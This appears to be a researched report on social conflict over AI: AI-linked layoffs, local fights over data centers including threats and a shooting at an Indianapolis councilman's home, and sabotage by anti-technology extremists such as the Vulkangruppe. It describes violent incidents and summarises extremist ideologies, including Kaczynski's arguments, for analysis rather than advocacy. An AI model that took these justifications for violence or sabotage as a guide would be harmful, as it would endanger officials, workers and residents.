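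In rich democracies, economic shocks of this kind have mostly changed votes and led to strikes and demonstrations. They have led to killing mainly where the state was weak or armed groups were already recruiting. Part of this contrast arises because researchers have tended to look for changes in voting in Europe and for homicides in Latin America. But two findings support it. Within Mexico, the same kind of job loss led to killings only in municipalities where traffickers were present. Dell and colleagues also note that earlier research, most of it from countries with strong institutions, found that job prospects had little effect on violent crime.

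There is little evidence about how often job losses lead to political violence. The Brazilian figures describe ordinary crime, and the European figures combine peaceful demonstrations with riots. No study cited here estimates how many attacks on people or property would follow a million layoffs. In rich countries the number is probably very small, because millions of people lose their jobs every year and political attacks remain rare.

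### The labor market in late 2026

At the end of 2026 the United States did not have mass unemployment. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Job growth had averaged 71,000 a month over the year. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that even slower growth could keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). Wages rose by 3 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent, so many people who kept their jobs were worse off.

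Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are growing from a low level. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, lists 692,510 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025. A summary of the same count on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), puts the number that employers attributed to AI at 142,393, about a fifth of the total. Of these, 20,992 came in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Insurers and makers of consumer goods, as well as technology companies, cited AI that month. Even so, American employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month.

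AI also creates jobs, but usually not for the people whose jobs it eliminates. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI with 319,000 new construction jobs on data centers. A laid-off customer service agent in her fifties is unlikely to take one of those construction jobs. The electricians who take them may gain the kind of bargaining power that Swedish factory workers had a century ago.

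Young people looking for their first job may have lost more than layoff figures show, because an employer that stops hiring graduates announces no layoffs. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below its expected level, according to an August 2026 Stanford study described by Faisal (2026) in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Graduates who aren't hired have no former employer to picket and no coworkers to organize with, and many may never learn that AI was the reason. They are also young and have few savings, like the men in Brazil whose crime rate rose most after a layoff.

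Forecasts for the coming years are much higher. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). It thinks most of the layoffs will come during a recession, when companies have tended to automate in the past. In the United States, one in 11 workers is roughly 15 million people. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.5 million layoffs a year, which the labor market might absorb with difficulty. If all 15 million lost their jobs in one recession and found no others, unemployment would rise to about 13 percent. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

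### Could AI be different?

Past shocks may be a poor guide if AI displaces people faster and in more occupations at once. Robots mostly affected factory workers, and Chinese competition hurt particular industries and towns. Displaced workers could sometimes move or retrain, but that would help little if AI could also do the new jobs. Unemployment insurance is designed for short gaps between jobs. The Brazilian evidence suggests that it could postpone some of the harm for a few months, until large numbers of people ran out of benefits at the same time.

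AI also threatens the jobs of educated workers, who mostly benefited from earlier automation. They tend to expect more from their careers, and some theories of revolution give a central role to educated people who cannot get the positions they expected. They may be better than displaced factory workers at organizing a movement, and some would know how to damage computer systems.

There are good replies to each of these points. Companies can adopt AI quickly without dismissing people quickly. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects another year of little hiring and little firing. Widespread job losses would also create a large bloc of voters that politicians would find hard to ignore. After the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterm elections, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that the party would probably propose job-creation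 incentives and more money for training. Educated people vote more, have more savings and find it easier to use courts and the press. They may also have more to lose from a criminal conviction, although Britto and colleagues found no sign that education made laid-off Brazilians less likely to turn to crime.

The United States lost jobs very quickly early in the pandemic. Unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, and Congress sharply increased benefits. Large protests and some riots followed that summer, but their main cause was the police killing of George Floyd. The comparison with AI is imperfect because most people in 2020 expected their jobs to come back, and workers displaced by AI might not.

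Whether governments can compensate people who lose their jobs may matter more than how quickly the jobs disappear. Colantone told Bocconi University that foreign competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas the firms that install robots are usually successful, so governments can tax them to help the people who lose out. Governments could do the same with AI, but only if they choose to and are able to tax the profits. A country whose call centers close because foreign companies have switched to AI would lose the jobs without gaining the tax revenue. The Philippines has more than a million workers in call centers and similar services. It also has armed insurgents, but they recruit mainly in poor rural areas, far from most of the offices where those jobs would disappear.

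## How disputes over data centers escalate

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The largest ones planned for AI would use as much electricity as a city. Disputes over where to build them are probably the most widespread organized conflict over AI in the United States. Most stay within planning boards, councils and courts, but a few have led to threats, and one apparently led to gunfire at a councilman's home.

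### From private talks to a public fight

A typical dispute begins before most residents have heard of the project. A developer finds land near high-voltage power lines, gets an option to buy it, and approaches the utility and local officials. It often asks the officials to sign nondisclosure agreements that stop them from naming the company or discussing the terms. Developers want secrecy partly because landowners raise their prices when they learn a large technology company is buying.

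A data center project usually becomes public when the developer applies to rezone the land. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many municipal boards were still working out whether data centers fit their zoning rules. Some considered waivers or tried to write new ordinances, and some had no zoning at all. A planning commission typically holds a hearing, and in most places an elected council makes the final decision. Meetings that few people used to attend now fill up. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) describes meetings that lasted hours and cities that moved them outdoors to fit everyone.

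If officials vote to approve a data center, opponents can still challenge the rezoning in court, petition for a referendum or, in some states, try to recall the officials who voted for it. Opponents in Port Washington, Wisconsin, began a recall campaign against their mayor over a large data center campus. A council can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt on new projects while it writes rules for them.

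A refusal does not always stop a project. In May, Fortune (2026) described one that went ahead weeks after residents voted against it. Developers can sometimes overturn a refusal by suing. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board voted in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for a data center. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land, and the township settled and let the project proceed. Small local governments have good reason to settle, because they may not be able to afford a long lawsuit.

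### Why anger turns on local officials

Residents often turn their anger on local officials at the rezoning stage, when they learn that the officials about to vote have known about the project for months. In Arizona, the city councils of Chandler and Tucson both voted unanimously against large projects. Newser's *Data Center Backlash Upends Local Politics Nationwide* reports that people there were angry about nondisclosure agreements that Amazon and other companies had long kept in force. In Sand Springs, Oklahoma, where a data center could become the city's biggest taxpayer, leaders have promised residents answers before any rezoning vote.

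Secrecy also makes practical complaints harder to settle, because residents cannot check what the developer has promised. Complaints about electricity bills reach furthest from the site, because a utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center may spread the cost over all its customers unless regulators make the data center pay. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one resident told local media (quoted in Fortune, June 2026).

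Cooling a data center can take large amounts of water. Operators promote closed-loop systems that use less, but critics reply that a big enough campus can still strain the local supply. Complaints can begin during construction. Since Meta began building a data center in Louisiana, residents nearby have said that their water is brown and smells of disinfectant, and many now drink only bottled water. Their reports do not establish the cause. People also object to fans and generators that run day and night, and to the loss of farmland.

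Local councils can decide what may be built on a piece of land, but state regulators usually set electricity rates. Council members are still easy to blame because they live nearby and vote in public under their own names, while a developer may apply through a little-known subsidiary. The Miami Herald cites an April study by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, which found that grievances were shifting from executives to local officials. It also quotes Clara Broekaert of the Soufan Center, who has seen threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects. This resembles the shift in targets in Yorkshire in 1812, from mills to their owners. But local officials also make the decision that opponents want to change, so they are more than a convenient substitute for executives.

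### How large the opposition is

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. The project tracks local opposition groups, petitions, data center projects and government decisions. It publishes free updates on political risks to data center projects and sells more detailed reports. Its latest quarterly report, released in September 2026, covers April to June. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the report's main results, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the previous quarter.

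| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 843 groups were spread across every state except Hawaii. The 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The number of groups doubled in the first three months of the year and then barely grew. Opposition may have leveled off, or the researchers may have found most of the existing groups by March.

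The "blocked or delayed" figures combine cancellations with postponements. Fortune reported six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that most of the 75 projects in that quarter were only delayed. A few very large projects can dominate the dollar totals. Newser gives $98 billion for April to June 2025, well above the figure for the same months of 2026. A developer turned away by one county may build in a neighboring county instead.

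The number of groups depends on the definition. As late as May, Fortune reported 188 groups in 40 states, less than half of Data Center Watch's total for the end of 2025. The totals also don't show how many people belong to each group. A petition against one project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, but anyone with internet access could sign it. 10a Labs also has a commercial interest, because companies that worry about opposition are more likely to buy its reports.

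Relae counted 16 data center projects canceled because of community opposition in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The 16 projects were worth an estimated $64 billion. Local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

### The shooting in Indianapolis

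Metrobloks proposed a $500 million data center in Indianapolis's historic Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood. The proposal met months of heated opposition, according to the Indianapolis Recorder. Ron Gibson, the Democrat who represents the area on the City-County Council, supported the project. He argued that the site had been underused for years and told reporters that construction would create about 300 jobs over three years, according to The Washington Times (2026). The city's Metropolitan Development Commission approved the rezoning in the week before the shooting.

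At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds at Gibson's front door and left a handwritten note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and neither was hurt. Gibson told Mirror Indy that the bullets struck a few steps from the table where his son had been playing the day before.

Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation, CBS News reported. By 7 April police had not arrested anyone or identified a suspect. At that point the note was the only public evidence of a motive. It shows the message the shooter wanted to send, but not whether he or she lived in the district, belonged to an opposition group or acted alone. The attack came just after opponents had lost a vote, but they could still go to court, lobby the council and campaign against its members.

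Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reported that opposition had been widespread across the county but had never turned violent before. Gibson still supported the data center after the shooting. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group led by former members of Congress Kyrsten Sinema and Garret Graves, blamed "increasingly heated and false language" from opponents. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, disputed the word "false" because data centers can have serious effects on the environment and the cost of living. Its reporter also saw a "powder keg" forming online, however.

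The dispute then returned to ordinary politics. On 1 July opponents packed another hearing and demanded a moratorium. The commission refused and instead advanced a special zoning district for data centers, according to WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026). Nine days later, *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Hedrick, 2026) reported that the council president, Maggie Lewis, would propose a moratorium herself to give the city and residents more time to study the effects. In December, Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) described election challenges to Gibson and other council members. The Black Church Coalition, a local group, had warned them in April to expect a fight.

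### The occupation in Amsterdam

Seven months later, on 6 November 2026, activists in a protest that was partly about war broke into a construction site in Westpoort, an industrial area of Amsterdam, where the developer Pure DC is building a €1 billion data center campus for Microsoft. Some climbed a crane and lit flares, and others clashed with police, who used pepper spray. Police detained 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, according to *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026).

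The climate and justice group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") organized the occupation of the Microsoft site in Amsterdam, and Extinction Rebellion joined it. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, reports that other groups also came and some people stormed the site and hung Palestinian flags. Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud and computing software to the Israeli military. Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas told a local broadcaster that the site would serve only "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide. As with the arson at Meudon, opposition to AI was mixed with opposition to war.

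In 2022 the Dutch government banned most new hyperscale data centers, defined as those that cover more than ten hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts. The Westpoort campus will draw 78 megawatts, but on paper it consists of three smaller data centers, and critics accuse the developer of using this to get around the ban. Opponents had already won a national rule, but construction began anyway. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the campus would use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam. That seems too high, since 78 megawatts running all year would supply roughly 270,000 Dutch households, fewer than the city has.

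The occupation was civil disobedience, but the clashes with police went beyond that. Microsoft replied that it respected people's right to express their views peacefully but did not condone unlawful or dangerous acts.

The occupation was part of two days of protest that organizers had announced in 15 European countries under the name "Stop Dirty Data Centres". Turnout was small at some other sites, with about a dozen people outside a data center near Berlin and about 100 outside the Polish parliament. More than 1,000 people, including representatives of about 40 local committees, had turned out for the movement in Milan on 10 October to demand a moratorium and a national strategy for the industry.

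### Threats and arrests

There appears to be no national count of threats against American officials over data centers, so the evidence is individual cases. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026) describes two. In December 2025 Amy Drake, a county councilwoman in northern Indiana, reported that while she was at a meeting about a data center, someone had "swatted" her family by making a false emergency call to send armed police to their home. In January 2026 police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a resident who had threatened to shoot city officials or contractors involved with a proposed data center.

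Developers receive threats too. In Imperial County, California, prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man with a felony for allegedly posting threats of violence in a Facebook group, according to *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. In September, Gliha and Freeman (2026) raised concerns in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that tension over data centers could lead to political violence.

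The news site Futurism found 37 arrests at meetings and protests over data centers in the United States between January and August 2026, plus 12 other occasions when someone called the police to a confrontation. Most of those arrested had acted peacefully, according to Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (2026). They included an Oklahoma farmer who spoke a few seconds past his time limit and a Kansas teacher who clapped after a speech. In Utah, the aggressor was a state senator, who slapped a phone out of a reporter's hand before police stepped in.

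The count probably misses some arrests, since it depends on news coverage. Even so, 37 is few compared with the hundreds of groups and public meetings involved, and Dutch police detained at least four times as many people in a single day. The arrests are a poor measure of violence, because an arrest for clapping has more to do with how a meeting was run than with how dangerous the crowd was. They may still affect later violence, since people arrested at a hearing may lose faith in hearings. A maintenance manager whom police arrested in Indiana called the arrest "a flex of power", meant to show that the law was on the officials' side.

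### Do legal channels prevent violence?

A common argument is that people who can win at a hearing or an election have less reason to turn to force. These legal channels do seem to be working for opponents of data centers, who often win. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, which lasts a year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused new connections to the electricity grid and ordered an audit. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in the year.

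*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several local governments that restricted data centers before any developer had applied to build one. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because its water supply is limited. One Kentucky county banned data centers permanently. Seventeen measures related to data centers advanced toward the ballot in the 2026 elections. Some laws address the grievances behind these disputes. South Dakota now requires large data centers to cover infrastructure costs, and some states have restricted nondisclosure agreements.

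In the November 2026 midterms, voters elected many Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers. *NBC exit poll*, an article in the data center trade publication DCD, reports that 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87 percent called them a factor of some kind. Those figures probably overstate the effect, since people tend to agree that an issue matters when asked about it, and the answers came disproportionately from Democrats. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, but politicians in both parties now act as if it might.

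It is much harder to tell whether any of this lowers violence. Testing it would require comparing places that adopted moratoria with similar places that did not, and there have been too few attacks to do that. The best evidence in favor is indirect. Opponents fought well over a hundred projects in the first half of 2026, and almost none of those fights led to an attack on a person. That could be because people had other ways to win, or because such attacks are always rare, whatever governments do.

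Moratoria may also move conflict from one place to another. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in nearby Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, did the same after developers approached neighboring towns. As more places adopt moratoria, developers have to concentrate on the rest, including towns with no zoning and little experience of large projects, where residents may have fewer ways to object. Opponents' success in one place can also encourage opponents elsewhere to push harder, although so far they have mostly done so at meetings and in elections.

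Many of the moratoria adopted in 2026 last a year or less, so their supporters will face the same decisions again in 2027, with higher expectations. The stockingers of Nottingham rioted in 1779, when Parliament rejected their bill a year after they had helped elect a sympathetic member. A pause that ends with the original project approved could disappoint people in a similar way. Pauses also hurt other people, such as landowners who had hoped to sell and construction workers who had expected jobs, though they can use the same legal channels.

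The argument is weakest for people who object to something other than the site. A family worried about its well may accept a different cooling system or location. The activists in Amsterdam wanted nobody to supply computing power for surveillance or war, which no zoning board could grant. Moving the data center to the next county would not reassure someone who thinks AI will kill everyone.

### If Washington overrode local rules

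Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state and local rules, would test the argument in the opposite case, where a legal channel is taken away. In 1996 Congress barred local governments from rejecting cell towers because of radio emissions that met federal standards, and it could limit the grounds for rejecting data centers in the same way. President Trump has supported rapid construction, but in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, he told officials not to propose overriding state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

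Developers could also avoid many local rules by building on federal land, where county zoning often has little force. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* reports that 17 of the 35 developments are for data center campuses.

Federal preemption might protect some council members, because opponents would gain less by frightening officials who no longer made the decision. But anger could shift to the companies, construction sites and federal officials. Residents would also have some reason to believe that objecting lawfully is pointless. Local officials who dislike losing their powers might side with the opponents and sue the federal government, which would keep part of the dispute in the courts.

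The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries natural gas through West Virginia and Virginia, gives a rough idea of what could follow federal preemption for data centers. In 2023 Congress ordered federal agencies to approve the pipeline and barred courts from reviewing the permits. Opponents chained themselves to equipment, and police made dozens of arrests, but the campaign did not turn to attacks on people. The pipeline opened in 2024. Preemption for data centers would affect far more communities at once, so it would create more opportunities for a lone attacker even if most opponents behaved the same way.

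The dispute over data centers could become more partisan. In August, Fortune (2026) called data centers one of the rare issues to cut across party lines, with hostility in Republican Nebraska and Wyoming as well as Democratic-leaning New Mexico. Some union leaders who usually back Democrats support the projects. After the midterms, however, several leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium. If Republicans responded with a law overriding local bans, people in conservative counties who oppose data centers would have to choose between their party and their local zoning boards.

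## Sabotage by anti-technology groups

Researchers use the term anti-technology extremism for the belief that modern technology as a whole should be rejected and that violence is justified to destroy it. People who hold this belief, or something close to it, have carried out bombings and arson since the 1970s, and some now name AI as a target. Far fewer people hold this belief than fight data centers. Most opponents of a data center object to that particular project, and many would settle for another site or a better design.

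### Kaczynski's argument

The most influential anti-technology extremist was Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician known as the Unabomber. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The dead were the owner of a computer store, an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist. In 1995 he offered to stop if a leading newspaper printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and The Washington Post published it that September.

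Kaczynski argued that human beings cannot adapt to industrial society because it leaves them few goals that take real effort and are within their own power to reach. He thought reform was useless because technology is a single system. Modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing, so a society cannot keep the medicine and give up the rest. He also argued that inventions start out optional and become compulsory. Once most people own cars, towns spread out, and people who would rather walk can no longer get to work on foot. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* explains that, in his view, the system traps even the people who appear to run it. He concluded that only the system's complete collapse would restore freedom.

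He also wrote about AI. He expected people to hand one decision after another to machines, until they depended on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

The claim that reform cannot work is open to doubt. Countries have given up particular technologies and kept the rest. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Germany closed its nuclear power stations. Kaczynski might have replied that such limits leave the system as strong as before. This disagreement affects the risk of violence, because people who think a society can restrict AI and still have antibiotics have a reason to use hearings and elections. Anyone who accepts Kaczynski's argument has little reason to, since even a permanent ban on data centers would leave the system in place.

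### Lubrano's three grievances and three milieus

Much of the recent research on this violence comes from Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano 2025) distinguishes three kinds of grievance against technology. Material grievances concern work and income, like those of the Luddites. Ontological grievances concern people's sense of who they are, and arise when they feel that technology cuts them off from each other and from nature. Existential grievances concern the survival of humanity. Lubrano places the most violent strain in the last category, among people who have given up on regulating technology and want to eradicate it. AI can provoke all three kinds, which is one reason extremists have adopted it as a symbol, according to *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano 2026).

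He finds anti-technology extremism mainly in three milieus, or loose ideological scenes, that otherwise have little in common.

- **Insurrectionary anarchists** oppose capitalism and the state, and believe that a "techno-elite" is using technology to build a "prison-society". They favor arson and sabotage and usually avoid killing.
- **Eco-extremists** side with wild nature against humanity. They do not expect to build a better society, and they advocate indiscriminate violence.
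- **Eco-fascists** believe that technology cuts a people off from its land and weakens the white race. They share the wider far right's readiness for mass murder, as in the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas.

All three see technology as a "megamachine", a single system that has absorbed the people inside it. They share this view but differ greatly in their willingness to kill, so the difference must come from their other beliefs. Kaczynski rejected both the main eco-extremist network and the eco-fascists who admired him.

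### Campaigns before the AI boom

The French group CLODO, whose initials stood for a committee to liquidate or misappropriate computers, was one of the first to attack them. In April 1980 it set fires at the Toulouse offices of Philips and CII-Honeywell-Bull, and it attacked other computer sites in the area until 1983. Its members said they worked with computers themselves and objected to their use for surveillance and control. They are not known to have injured anyone, and the police never caught them.

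The Earth Liberation Front opposed technology mainly because of the damage it does to nature. HSToday attributes more than 189 arson and vandalism attacks over three decades, none of them fatal, to this group and the Animal Liberation Front. In 2004 the FBI counted more than 1,100 crimes since 1976, but its figure included related groups. One attack, on the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998, caused $12 million of the nearly $43 million in damage that the two fronts did within six years.

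Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, an eco-extremist network known by its Spanish initials, ITS, began in 2011 by mailing bombs to nanotechnology researchers in Mexico. Lubrano holds it responsible for killing a nanotechnology scientist that year. In 2017 one of its parcel bombs injured Óscar Landerretche, the chairman of Chile's state copper company, at his home. ITS has claimed 48 attacks, but that total is unreliable because the network has falsely claimed several murders in the United States.

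The burning of mobile phone masts in 2020 involved less ideology. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a false theory circulated online that 5G mobile networks caused the disease or helped it spread. By early May arsonists had attacked nearly 80 masts in Britain, many of which did not carry 5G, and others had burned masts in the Netherlands. People also threatened telephone engineers in the street. Lubrano cites attacks on 5G networks as evidence that anti-technology violence has attracted the far right, especially eco-fascists. That may be true of some attackers, but those who burned masts to stop a virus did not necessarily want to abolish technology.

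### The Vulkangruppe and the Berlin power cuts

The Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") is a German anarchist network that has attacked railways, power lines and other infrastructure since 2011. Lubrano attributes at least 13 attacks to it, or slightly fewer than one a year. In March 2024 it sabotaged the power supply of Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. Production stopped for several days, and Tesla estimated the damage at several hundred million euros.

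In September 2025 anarchists, not necessarily from the same network, attacked the power supply of the Adlershof technology park in Berlin. About 50,000 households lost electricity, according to n-tv's *Berliner Stromausfall-Verdächtige wehren sich gegen Razzia* (2026). Six months later police searched homes across Germany and seized the suspects' devices. By July 2026 the suspects were trying to stop investigators from examining the devices.

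A second arson attack, in January 2026, caused what n-tv's *Stromausfall im Januar* (2026) calls Berlin's largest power cut since the Second World War. Some areas had no electricity for five days. Lubrano reports that 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power, and HSToday adds four hospitals. Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) gives a consistent figure of about 100,000 people and reports that they also had no heating. The Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and said it had wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and the data centers that use so much power for AI, but most of the people it harmed were ordinary residents.

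In July a commission of experts called the attack terrorism, according to InternetUA's *Масштабний блекаут у Берліні визнали наслідком терористичного нападу* (2026), although its report did not discuss the attackers' possible motives. Federal prosecutors are investigating sabotage, arson and membership in a terrorist organization. Sabotage is the better word if the group only wanted to shut down an industry, but the attack was terrorism if the group also meant to frighten the city. Mandurino reported in July that investigators had apparently identified suspects.

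### Attacks on AI sites

In June 2025, arsonists attacked a microchip factory in Berlin. HSToday links the fire to anarchist publications' growing alarm about AI. An arson attack at Meudon that November had a closer connection to AI because the site was meant for AI training.

On 7 April 2026, anarchists used incendiary devices at the construction site of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna university's new technology center in Pisa. At about the same time, others attacked electrical facilities that supply arms factories near Bourges, in central France. The cells that claimed the two attacks denounced the link between technology, research and warfare. Lubrano does not list AI among their complaints, so the Pisa attack is a weaker example of an attack over AI than the one in Meudon.

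Late on 15 September 2026, about ten people smashed several windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, an AI research institute, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). The headline of Wilkins's article describes the lab as ransacked, but the police mentioned no damage inside. Vandals also hit an AI company's building nearby. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near Mila and later released her without conditions. Nobody has shown that the participants belonged to an anti-technology group.

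The attack came hours before the start of All In, an AI conference that Mila had helped to organize. The next day protesters gathered outside the conference, many of them masked, and some chanted "burn down data centers". *« On vit dans une dystopie »* (Maari, 2026) describes people there with very different concerns. A woman from Sherbrooke opposed a data center planned 600 meters from homes because of its noise, its water and electricity use, and its possible use for surveillance and military targeting. A member of PauseAI, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, was worried by recent warnings from people who had worked in the industry. An environmental activist had come as a volunteer medic. The protest turned violent, and a photojournalist says police officers pepper-sprayed and beat him.

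Environmental groups have also begun to target AI sites without adopting anti-technology extremism. *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons filled with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at a future Microsoft data center in July 2026.

### Why attackers choose infrastructure more often than people

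Lubrano divides anti-technology violence into attacks on infrastructure and attacks on people who represent technology, such as executives and researchers. People who attack infrastructure hope to disable something the technological system needs and so hasten its collapse. People who attack an executive mostly want to set an example for others, which anarchists have long called "propaganda of the deed". In 2012, for instance, Italian anarchists shot and wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company. Lubrano puts the April 2026 firebombing of Sam Altman's home in the same category.

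Attacks on infrastructure are more common partly because insurrectionary anarchists, who carry out many of them, usually avoid killing. The ideology also gives them a strategic reason. If nobody controls the technological system, as Kaczynski believed, killing an executive achieves little because someone else will take the job. Kaczynski killed people anyway, and wrote that he did so to get his message before the public. It probably also matters that an arsonist at an empty site does not have to face a victim, and that sympathizers can forgive a burned cable more easily than a death.

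These attacks rarely kill anyone, but they can affect many people. Sabotage of French high-speed railways at the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics disrupted the journeys of about 800,000 passengers. A 2025 arson attack during the Cannes Film Festival cut power to about 160,000 homes. In Grenoble in 2022, anarchists targeting two companies in the microchip industry also cut power to thousands of people. The low death toll is partly luck, because a winter power cut can kill someone who relies on medical equipment at home, whatever the attackers intended.

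Lubrano thinks both kinds of attack tend to escalate, because attacks on people inspire imitators, and attackers who want the system to collapse have reason to cause ever more damage. The record only partly supports him. The Vulkangruppe's attacks have become more damaging since 2024, but the Earth Liberation Front was active for years without turning to murder.

### How earlier campaigns ended

Police work ended two of the campaigns. David Kaczynski recognized his brother's ideas in the published essay, and his family went to the FBI, which arrested Theodore in April 1996. The Earth Liberation Front declined after the FBI's Operation Backfire, which ran from 2004 to 2008. An informant secretly recorded his former accomplices, others then cooperated with investigators, and some members received long prison sentences. HSToday also attributes the group's decline to the wider crackdown on domestic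 terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

ITS lost support among other extremists as its statements became more hostile to humanity in general. Kaczynski repudiated it in 2012, and several other extremists had done so by 2016. In 2019, Chilean police arrested a man who was later convicted of several ITS bombings, including the one at Landerretche's home. If one person carried out several of the attacks, the network was probably much smaller than the number of attacks it claimed would suggest.

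CLODO's attacks stopped without any known arrests. Arson against phone masts became much less common after the first months of the pandemic, though it is hard to tell whether this was because of prosecutions or because people lost interest in the theory. The Vulkangruppe was still carrying out attacks in 2026, about 15 years after it began. Small cells with no leader are hard to infiltrate, and the police may be dealing with several groups that use the same name.

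### What sabotage achieved

None of these campaigns stopped the technology it attacked. Computers spread through France in the 1980s despite CLODO. Vail rebuilt the burned lodge and opened the expansion the arsonists had opposed. Britain continued to build its 5G network. Tesla's factory was running again within about a week, and two months later the local council approved a plan to expand it.

Opponents of genetically modified crops were more successful. Activists in France and Britain destroyed many field trials around 2000, and European farmers still grow very few of these crops. But many consumers and several governments also opposed the crops, so sabotage was at most part of the reason.

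Sabotage has done much less to hinder AI than lawful opposition, which helped to block or delay American data center projects worth $68 billion in one quarter of 2026. Even the attack on Tesla, one of the most expensive recorded here, cost only a small fraction of that. Sabotage could still make AI more expensive by forcing companies to pay for guards, insurance and backup power. That would probably be a small cost to companies already spending billions on each site, though it could matter more to a university laboratory.

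Violence has been more useful as publicity. Kaczynski's essay would probably have had few readers without his bombings, and extremists with opposing politics still quote it. In April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. He ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled with more than 200,000 followers. Very few of those followers are likely to attack anything, but an account that size gives extremist ideas an audience that Kaczynski needed a national newspaper to reach in 1995.

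### New violence or a new label?

Lubrano argues that anti-technology violence is escalating. He does not think anyone is directing it, but he sees scattered attackers converging on similar targets. However, there is no comprehensive database of attacks, so nobody can say whether there are more than ten years ago. Europol reports that left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. These figures can't establish a trend in anti-technology violence, because many of the anarchist attacks had nothing to do with technology and the percentages also change when jihadist or far-right attacks become more or less common.

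Some of the apparent rise is probably older kinds of violence newly labelled as anti-technology. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, separates extremists whose final goal is to destroy technology from those who add hostility to technology to an older ideology. The anarchist magazine *325* is an example of the second group. A 2025 GNET analysis found that its thirteenth issue treats AI as the most visible form of a system that insurrectionary anarchists have long opposed.

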